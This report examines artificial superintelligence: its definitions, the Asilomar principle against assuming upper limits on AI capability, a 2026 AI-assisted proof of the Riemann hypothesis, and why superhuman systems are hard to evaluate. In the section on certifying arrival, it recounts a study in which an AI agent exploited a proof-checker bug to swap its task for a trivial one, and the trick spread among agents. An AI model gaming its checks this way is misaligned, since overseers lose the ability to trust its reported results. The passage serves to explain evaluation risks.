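# Artificial superintelligence and the argument that no upper limit on its capabilities can be fixed in advance

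## What superintelligence means and what a ceiling on it would be

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would far exceed human ability across virtually all domains. People have imagined it doing things far beyond present technology, such as building machines atom by atom or ending ageing. Whether it could do them depends on the limits of its abilities, and a common view is that nobody can know those limits in advance. That view is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that its abilities would have no limits.

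Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI roughly as able as a single human across most cognitive tasks. Many writers use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticises as a source of confusion. The difference matters for any discussion of limits because humans prove that a physical system can have human-level ability, but there is no known example of ability far above that level.

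### From the ultraintelligent machine to ASI

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the loop behind it is now called recursive self-improvement. He guessed that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how its successors would work, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

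The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea under the name "superintelligence". His 1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as a mind far more capable than the most gifted people at almost everything, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with others. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains" that matter to us. Later authors usually repeat this definition.

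"Virtually all" allows a superintelligence to be weaker than humans in some domains. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the definition with a hypothetical superintelligence that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains, and contrasts it with a "savant", a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are savants. Proving that a machine cannot do one particular task would therefore not prove that it is not superintelligent.

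The most demanding of these definitions comes from Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and the report gives rough numbers for this threshold. Both definitions draw on the Legg–Hutter score, a mathematical measure of an agent's average success over all computable tasks, weighted toward simpler ones. The report uses the score as a guide and does not try to compute it for real systems.

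The standard of comparison rose from one clever person in Good's definition to something like a whole research field in DeepMind's, though comparisons with groups are older than 2026. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) finds one in Bostrom, who compared machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity" as well as with individuals. All these definitions set a lower limit for superintelligence but no upper limit.

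Bostrom also distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definition of each. Suppose a doctor has a patient whose illness nobody can identify. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, "but much faster", so this doctor could read everything ever published on the symptoms in a morning. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system, like a thousand doctors who each investigate a different diagnosis and pool their findings. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", so the doctor could grasp a mechanism of disease that no human could understand even after a lifetime of study.

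A machine can have one form of superintelligence without the others. For example, its hardware might limit it to human speed while it is still superintelligent in quality. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Bostrom nonetheless thought that the forms converge in the long run. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, each form has its own "direct reach", the tasks it is especially good at, but any of them could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. If he was right, a limit on one form, such as a limit on how fast a single mind can run, need not limit what machines eventually achieve.

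### Intelligence, capability and power

A doctor who loses her laboratory is as intelligent as she was before, but she can no longer test a patient's blood to choose the drug that would work, so she has lost a capability. A capability is something a system can bring about, such as curing a disease or proving a theorem, and it may depend on instruments, materials and time as much as on thought. Power is command over the money, staff and permissions needed to get the laboratory back, including command over people who would rather she did not have it, and a mediocre hospital director may have more power than the doctor does.

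Intelligence is the hardest of these notions to define. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats it as the ability to draw up a realistic list of the ways the world might be, rather than as mere computing capacity. A doctor, for example, would need to have the right illness on her list of suspects. The paper concedes that this only moves the vagueness into the word "realistic". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, makes the related complaint that he never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way.

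According to the same critique, Bostrom moves from intelligence to power by holding that a system with enough intelligence relative to its rivals will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for world domination. That may be true, but it needs its own argument because, as the example of the doctor shows, a highly intelligent mind can still lack the means to act.

Asking about a ceiling on capabilities avoids some of this trouble because it doesn't require an agreed scale, as a ceiling on intelligence would. We can take each feat separately and ask whether any system could achieve it. The question also covers obstacles that have little to do with intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list two of these among the basic limits on ASI: some experiments can run only as fast as the physical processes they study, and rearranging matter takes time and energy however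 good the plan is.

### What a ceiling could be

A ceiling is the level of capability that a system cannot exceed, whatever the cause. The causes differ enough that "the ceiling" is ambiguous unless a writer specifies the cause.

Some ceilings are proven limits, which follow from accepted physics or a mathematical proof and hold for every possible system. For example, if a laboratory is on another planet, no doctor can receive its test results sooner than light could carry them.

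Other ceilings apply only to a particular technology. However skilled a doctor is, she can't see a virus until she swaps her stethoscope for an electron microscope. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, that even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best system some other method could produce with the same computing power.

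The level that people and machines reach in practice may also fall short of what the technology allows. A hospital may own a microscope but have no money for a technician. For AI, Genewein and colleagues mention the cost of ever larger computers, the supply of energy and hardware, and a shortage of training data. Any of these could halt progress before the technology reaches its own limit.

Let P be the capability reached in practice, T the most the technology allows, and L the most that logic and physics allow, so that P ≤ T ≤ L. Only L is fixed, since T changes whenever somebody invents a new method and P changes with money and effort. Knowing L therefore gives an upper bound on the other two but no estimate of them, and Genewein and colleagues expect that the gap could be considerable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that writers on recursive self-improvement sometimes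 overlook this gap, tacitly assuming that the process would reach the limits of intelligence and then modelling the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The process might level off well below those limits, and two such processes might level off at different levels of capability.

A ceiling on AI's capabilities is different from a limit on how fast they grow. Let A(t) be the level of AI at time t, measured in years. A ceiling is a level A* that A(t) can never cross. If A can rise by at most c each year, then A(t) ≤ A(0) + ct. This limit rules out no level forever, but it keeps a high enough level out of reach for a very long time. For someone planning the next twenty years, the two can look much alike.

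### No ceiling, a high ceiling, an unknown ceiling

Three claims about the ceiling sound similar but need different support. In medicine, "there is no ceiling" means that for every illness, however advanced, some possible doctor could cure it. "The ceiling is very high" means that a possible doctor could cure far more than anyone can today. "The ceiling cannot be stated in advance" means that nobody can now list the illnesses that no possible doctor could cure.

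Proven limits refute the claim that ASI's capabilities have no ceiling at all. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of ASI seriously, state flatly that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

The ceiling may well be very high, but this is a positive claim about machines and needs evidence. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom as thinking that nobody knows how smart a mind can be, but that we can still be confident that machines could far exceed biological minds, partly because electronic components run some ten million times faster than neurons. These views are compatible, because we can know that the limit is far above biological minds without knowing where it is.

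This report examines the thesis that the ceiling cannot be stated in advance. The thesis concerns what people know, so it is compatible with a low ceiling. If AI progress stopped for good next year, it could still be true that nobody had been in a position to predict it. The thesis also does not imply that an ASI would achieve any particular feat. If nobody can rule out that an ASI would cure a certain illness, it does not follow that an ASI would cure it, or even that it probably would.

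### The Capability Caution Principle

The best-known public form of the thesis comes from a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 principles the conference produced. The 19th, "Capability Caution", is that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It appears under the heading "Longer-term Issues", with principles on catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

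The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected a wide range of existing views, surveyed the participants before the meeting, revised the drafts in small groups, and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. That threshold probably favoured mild wording, and the principle on upper limits is mild, since it rules out strong assumptions but allows tentative estimates. Read literally, it also rules out assuming that there is no upper limit, because that is itself a strong assumption.

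*How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), FLI's own commentary, went further than the principle. It explained the principle as advice that, until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, it is safer to assume that no upper limits exist. This is defensible as a rule for planning, but the principle does not support concluding that there are no limits just because they are unknown.

Conn also interviewed researchers about the principle. All of them broadly agreed that one should not assume upper limits, but this was to be expected because they had signed the principles. Stefano Ermon of Stanford argued that people a hundred years ago would have struggled to imagine the present, so we should be cautious about our own predictions. Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not want artificial limits placed on how advanced AI can be. His colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what AI and people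 could do together. Only Ermon's reason bears directly on whether anyone can locate a ceiling, since Banavar and Rossi were mostly expressing hopes for the technology.

The sharpest disagreement was between Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Dan Weld of the University of Washington, over whether preparing for the worst case has drawbacks. Neither claimed to know where the ceiling lies. Yampolskiy compared the principle to practice in cryptography, where the default is to prepare for the worst case. He said AI safety researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable, and that "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape". Weld agreed with the principle as a matter of scientific method, but it bothered him because he thought it suggested that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought this would distract from nearer problems such as job losses or a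 terrorist's use of AI. If Weld is right that attention is scarce, preparing for the worst case leaves less of it for those problems, and Yampolskiy's argument needs some estimate of how likely the worst case is.

### The argument in steps

The principle rests on a lack of consensus, which is weak support. Experts can disagree about a question that one side has already answered correctly. The fuller argument, whose pieces appear in Genewein and colleagues, tries to show why nobody has the answer:

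1. Machine ability need not stop at or near the human level.
2. Proven limits hold for every system, but they do not decide whether an ASI could have most of the particular capabilities that people ask about.
3. Neither present trends nor expert foresight shows where progress will stop.
4. Therefore nobody can now fix a ceiling on what an ASI could do, beyond the outer bounds that proven limits already set.

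Each premise rules out one way of fixing the ceiling in advance. If machines had to stop near the human level, we would know roughly where the ceiling was, because we know roughly what people can do. If proven limits settled particular cases, physicists and mathematicians could work out the ceiling from those limits before anyone built the systems. If trends were reliable enough, forecasters could work it out by extending the record of existing systems to the point where it flattens.

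The conclusion follows only if there are no other ways to fix a ceiling. Someone who found another way could accept all three premises and still fix a ceiling for a particular capability. For instance, a detailed study of that capability might show what it requires and whether any machine could supply it. The conclusion also includes the word "now", which leaves open that better theory or more experience with advanced systems might reveal a ceiling that nobody can identify in 2026.

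## Why superintelligence is still called hypothetical

Superintelligence can be called hypothetical in two senses. The first is that, on most accounts, nobody has built it. The second is that it cannot exist at all, like a perpetual motion machine, which is what some writers think of machines far beyond human ability. Whether one already exists is a separate question from whether one is possible, and in November 2026 Elon Musk announced that one did exist.

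### DeepMind's bar for ASI

To judge an announcement like Musk's, we need a definition that a machine could clearly fail to meet. Genewein and colleagues offer the most concrete one. By their definition, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning available in 2010. It would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

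The numbers are illustrative, but they set a high minimum. Even a group of ten thousand would put 100,000 person-years of work into one problem.

The date matters because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a comparison with "humans" in general would keep shifting. A group of people could even match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that. They also compare the ASI with the best result the group could achieve in any arrangement, including letting its most talented member work alone. For a task like driving a car, the ASI is compared with the group's best driver, because having ten thousand people steer together would not improve the driving.

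Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as an ASI only if adding a large group of people to it made almost no difference to its performance. They preferred the first definition, partly because readers might conclude from the stricter one that people would have no role left, even though someone would still have to direct the system toward results that people find worthwhile. They added that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad range of tasks, would arguably be superintelligent in a weaker sense.

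### The Riemann hypothesis

The claims of November 2026 followed a result in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any complex number s with real part greater than 1 is the sum

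ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except s = 1. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. Number theorists care about these zeros because their positions determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate.

Alpöge published a short note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept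 the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Using Lean to check an AI model's proof is not circular, because Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules, whereas an AI model is statistical, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran the whole proof through Lean's checker and a second, independently written one, and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that he found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released shorter versions, the more compact of which has about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein finished checking that version a day later and again found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

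By early December 2026, computers had thoroughly checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no journal had published a complete account that people could read. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, according to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026). Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument, but it still rests on thirteen statements that he has not proved in readable form. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

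These gaps mostly concern understanding and official recognition. They give little reason to doubt that the theorem is true, because an error would have to get past several checkers that different people wrote in different languages.

### Musk, LeCun and Wang

On 22 November Musk wrote on X that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (Mint, *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns*). He had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before, but he did not name the model he meant or give evidence (El Cronista, 2026).

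Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere in any conditions without help. *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (NDTV, 2026) gives his post in full. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. None of the posts NDTV quotes cites test results.

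Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took a position between the two, that superintelligence is arriving. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his argument. Wang thinks the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have devised. He considers AI research much less demanding, so he concludes that models that can prove the hypothesis must be intelligent enough to automate that research and to speed up biology, economics and weapons research. He thinks the models still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

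All three men have a stake in this question. Musk and Wang run organisations that develop AI, and LeCun works on an alternative to today's language models. But readers can test their statements against DeepMind's threshold without deciding whom to trust.

### The best systems of late 2026 against the bar

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence that an AI can outdo a whole research field on a single problem. Mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years, so another ten years of work would probably have failed too. But nobody had organised ten thousand mathematicians to try. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that many experts spent little time on the problem because they saw no clear path to a solution.

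Claude also had help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from a note by Alpöge, who says that he was combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous case. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude might have found the way by itself, but nobody has shown that it could. If it needed Alpöge, then Claude with a human did better than Claude alone, and it would fail the stricter "human obsolescence" definition on the problem that people cite as its greatest success.

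The proof easily met the speed target of one year, a tenth of ten years. The work took six weeks, according to a BBC report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. It may have taken longer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that it was working on the problem with Claude and did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. But the work would have missed the target only if it had taken more than eight times as long as the BBC reported.

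Examples of AI that is only faster than people are easier to find. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A large team of programmers could presumably do the same job given ten years, so the example does not show that the AI can achieve more than such a team.

There is much less evidence of reliability. The Riemann proof is not an isolated success. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and in October it posted hundreds of further mathematical results. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem. But to judge how reliable these systems are, we would need to know how often they fail, and companies have little reason to announce the problems their models failed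 to solve. Anthropic's low expectations in August also suggest that even the developers could not predict which problems their model would solve.

The systems clearly fall short on breadth. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI. LeCun's example of physical skill supports this, because cooking, nursing, building and a large share of everything else people do depend on it, which is too much to fall within the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. Driving in every possible condition, another of his examples, could be one of those exceptions. His remark about the 20 hours is weaker evidence, since DeepMind's bar depends on how well and how fast a system performs a task, and a machine could pass it after far more practice than a person needs.

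Some of the missing abilities are mental. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that AI still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). The proof is a good reason to drop his claim about breakthroughs, but it has little bearing on whether a model can learn a job by doing it.

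For many tasks, nobody can compare an AI's work with what a large group of human experts would produce. For example, nobody knows how good a tax system ten thousand coordinated experts would design in ten years if they wanted it to be both fair and simple, so nobody can say whether an AI's proposal is better. The Riemann hypothesis is unusual because people have long tried and failed to settle it, and an answer is either right or wrong.

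### From one proof to every field

If Wang's argument worked, the lack of breadth would look temporary. The argument depends on a single scale of difficulty, where a system that can solve the hardest problem can also solve every easier one. Narrow systems such as pocket calculators show that machines need not work this way. Success at very hard mathematics is a fairly good sign of general ability in people, but we cannot assume the same is true of a system with a very different mix of strengths.

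Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A program can check a proof quickly, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn which ones succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, argues in a post quoted by thezvi that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, we can learn a lot from the proof about how well AI will do at programming, and perhaps at AI research, where a developer can often measure whether a change has helped. We can learn less about how it will do in medicine, where testing a treatment for a slow disease may take years, or in politics, where people disagree over what would count as success.

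It is reasonable to suspect that the famous problems AI solved earlier may just have been easy for machines. Yudkowsky also argues that this is harder to believe of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This makes the proof better evidence of general mathematical ability, though not of ability outside mathematics.

The proof also built on earlier human work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who checked it on his own computer, told Bloomberg that it draws on decades of research into the hypothesis and into formalising mathematics, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. The same model might have much less to work with in a field with less accumulated knowledge. Wang's own list of what is missing includes know-how and the ability to run experiments, and a system without them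 cannot yet outperform a research field in biology, however intelligent it is. He may be right that developers will soon fill these gaps, but DeepMind's bar concerns what a system can do now.

### Superintelligence as a brand name

Some of the confusion arises because companies and the US government now use "superintelligence" for ordinary AI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". For now, the new term has the same federal statutory definition as the old one, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

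That statute, 15 U.S.C. § 9401, covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. A program that recommends films would probably qualify. By the order's definition, then, superintelligence had already existed for many years when Musk made his announcement.

*Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the order as justifying the new name by the technology's "transformative capabilities" and the "limitless opportunities" it creates. The order sets no level of ability that a system must reach, but it gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, though only Congress can change the statute. According to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump wrote in late November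 that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, and praised his "ACCURACY in language".

Companies had begun to use the word "superintelligence" before the order. Meta adopted it in June 2025 and now calls its AI team Meta Superintelligence Labs. After the order, Musk said he would change his company's name from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the name change "just marketing", as The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* reports.

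Trump's order did not make any program more capable, so the name is no evidence of what a system can do. Using the name can still do harm, because it makes different claims sound the same. Tom's Hardware mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban the development of superintelligence. The bill makes sense if the word means a machine that outperforms whole research fields, but as the order uses the word, the bill would ban developing software that recommends films.

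### Why arrival would be hard to certify

If a company announced next year that it had built an ASI by DeepMind's definition, nobody could check the claim directly. That would mean comparing the system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years without anything invented since 2010. Testers would need a substitute, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that a good one exists. They call this the evaluation problem and list it among the obstacles that could slow AI development, because developers also need tests to tell whether a new system is better than the last.

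Existing tests quickly stop being useful, because once the best systems answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer show which is better or how far either exceeds the top mark. Harder questions help for a while, but somebody has to write them and know the answers. Above human level, people can no longer provide model answers, and they cannot judge a machine's work nearly as fast as the machine produces it. This can happen quickly even in a field where answers are either right or wrong. In the case of the Riemann proof, mathematicians had to let computers check an argument that none of them yet understood.

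Relying on automatic checks is risky because a capable system may find a way to pass the check without doing the task. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against the same trick by comparing Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. They could do this because experts had already agreed on a precise statement, but most tasks outside mathematics have no such statement.

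Even a test that nobody could cheat would contain only a limited number of tasks, and a system might pass it by being good at just those tasks. AIXI, an idealised agent, attains the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, yet Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised system may beat it on any particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to win only as the range of tasks becomes broad enough. A tester with a fixed list therefore cannot be sure whether a high mark reflects general ability or skill at the listed tasks. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how to design a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence.

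Researchers have suggested two ways to test for superintelligence. AI systems could write new tests automatically, for instance by setting problems for one another or competing in zero-sum games. This would supply endless questions, but a system that beats every other machine may still be worse than a large group of people at tasks the machines never set. Alternatively, testers could give a system an open-ended goal that requires many abilities at once, such as making scientific progress. Real discoveries are rare, however, so such a test would be slow and its results noisy.

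It is much easier to show that a system is not an ASI than that it is one, because broad failure at everyday tasks is enough. We can therefore be fairly confident that the systems of late 2026 don't meet DeepMind's standard. If later systems stop failing in such obvious ways, we will become less confident of this, possibly long before anyone can show that an ASI exists.

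## Whether machine ability stops near the human level

Today's AI systems may fail at ordinary tasks only temporarily, or machines may level off near the human level. The argument that nobody can state the upper limit in advance starts from the premise that machines need not level off there.

### The "no human ceiling" assumption

Google DeepMind plans its safety research on the assumption that AI will keep improving at a task after it has matched the most capable human. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "no human ceiling" assumption. Because people find it hard to supervise a system more capable than they are, the paper proposes that AI should help with the supervision. The assumption only has to be a serious possibility to justify this proposal. Shah and colleagues think the evidence favours it because machines have already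 passed the best humans at several tasks, AI systems are becoming more general, and there seems to be no good reason why progress should stop at the human level.

Chess shows most clearly that machines can pass the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs kept improving afterwards. By 2024 the best of them had a rating of 3643 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to take this share of the points:

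E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is 761, so E is about 0.988, and the program could expect 98.8% of the points against the strongest human player in history. The figure is rough, because chess programs get their ratings by playing one another. But if chess ability had a ceiling at the human level, programs would have stopped improving soon after 1997.

Shah and colleagues add the board games Go and shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape more accurately than any scientist can. Some of these examples are hard, since Go is much harder for a computer than chess, and predicting protein shapes is a real scientific problem.

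Each of these programs does only one thing, so the trend toward general systems matters. When Shah and colleagues wrote, their best example was OpenAI's o1, which had reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and also did well at mathematics and science. General models have since gone much further. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes an exhibition match at the finals of one of the hardest programming contests. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human. OpenAI sponsored the event, and the system needed hours for the hardest problems, but it ran on a general model with only a small program around it to let it think for longer.

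The claim that nothing would stop progress at the human level has the weakest support. Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that progress would stop there and found none, but they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". They also point out that many superhuman systems work quite differently from people, so human limits need not apply to them. However, their failure to find an argument is evidence only to the extent that their search was thorough, and critics have proposed several arguments of the kind they were looking for.

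### What machines gain from more computing power

Unlike a human brain, an AI can be expanded by buying more computers. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that an AI gains over people as its computers improve. They note that today's models can already take in several books in seconds. With more computing power, an AI can think faster or follow many lines of thought at once, and it can hold far more in working memory than a person can. It can also move to new hardware, so it need not stop working when its current machine wears out.

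Exact copying may matter most. A medical school needs years to train each new doctor, and every student starts from the beginning. A hospital with one excellent artificial doctor and enough computers could make a thousand copies the same day, each with everything the original had learned from its patients. It could shut the copies down when demand fell and restart them later without losing anything.

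The copies could also pool their experience. A human doctor who learns something from an unusual case has to put it into words, and her colleagues have to read and understand her account. Identical copies of an AI could instead combine the changes that each case made to their internal settings, so that every copy learned from every patient.

Digital minds have disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues mention that brains may use energy more efficiently, since analogue computation can in principle. They also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people benefit from communicating slowly. People can take in and pass on so little that they have to compress what they know into general ideas, which a machine that can transmit everything may never need to form. If Lawrence is right, more bandwidth could give an AI more information without improving its understanding. Genewein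 and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to teach models to reason with human ideas, but they are unsure whether this is enough.

### How many copies would match a research field

These advantages suggest that machines could outdo large human organisations even if no single machine was ever more able than a human expert. Suppose a company can run N copies of a system that is exactly as good as a human expert, and each copy works s times as fast as a person. In a year they do

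W = N × s

person-years of work. To reach DeepMind's threshold for ASI, they would have to do at least 100,000 person-years of work in about a year. So the company needs N × s = 100,000, for example 10,000 copies that each work ten times as fast as a person.

Suppose the company can at first afford only 1,000 copies at human speed, a hundredth of what it needs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly growth from better hardware (1.5), greater spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3) to get 11.25, then round down. If that growth continued and all of it went into running copies, the company could run enough of them after two years. If poor coordination wasted 90% of the copies' effort, it would need one more year. If spending stopped growing, effective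 compute would still grow at least fourfold a year, and the company would need a little over three years without the waste, or about five with it.

The calculation measures effort rather than results. A thousand copies of one doctor have the same blind spots, so if one misses a diagnosis, the others probably will too. Genewein and colleagues say that groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial. If experiments take up two years of a ten-year project, no number of artificial experts can finish it in one year.

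Later systems may also need much more computing power per copy, which would slow the growth in their number. And the calculation starts from a system as good as a human expert, but no system yet matches experts across most tasks. If one did, the ability of a single copy would be a poor guide to what a million copies could do. Genewein and colleagues similarly think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations".

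### Walsh on limits close above us

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its complexity and that we would discover only by reaching them. He compares them with Dunbar's number, an apparent limit of between 100 and 250 on the stable relationships in a human social group. No law of physics sets that number, which researchers inferred from the link between brain size and group size in primates. Walsh concedes that there is no reason to think humans are at or near such a limit, but he sees equally little reason to think it is far above us.

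This is a good argument against confidence that the ceiling is very high, but it does not support a ceiling at the human level, and Walsh did not intend it to. He expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, and he was arguing against the idea that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. Dunbar's number is also an awkward example of a human limit that might apply to machines, because if it depends on brain size, more hardware could raise it.

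Walsh also shows how a system could improve forever and still have a ceiling. If each improvement is half the size of the last, the system never gets beyond double its original ability. More generally, let its starting ability be 1, let the first improvement be g, and let each later improvement be r times the one before, with r less than 1. The total approaches

1 + g / (1 − r)

With g = 1/2, the limit is 2 if r = 1/2 and 6 if r = 0.9. The limit therefore depends heavily on how quickly the returns diminish, which nobody knows for AI, and nothing in the formula ties it to human ability.

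His best-known objection is that faster computers will not automatically produce more intelligence, just as a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He is right, and this defeats any argument that infers superintelligence from faster chips alone. But the calculation about copies starts from a system that already matches a human expert, and a chess player who gets ten times as long to think about each move usually plays better.

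### Kelly on the many dimensions of intelligence

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities rather than a single scale on which machines could rise past us. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody thinks squirrels are more intelligent than people. Kelly expects machines, too, to surpass us in some ways and fall short in others, so he considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He adds that engineers can never optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised machine.

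Kelly is right that no single number captures all these abilities, and the unevenness of current systems fits his view well. But the usual definitions of superintelligence don't require such a number, because they compare machines with people task by task. The trade-off Kelly describes is no obstacle either, because a machine only has to outperform people, and it can do that even if specialised machines outperform it. If no single machine could outperform people in this way, a collection of specialised ones might.

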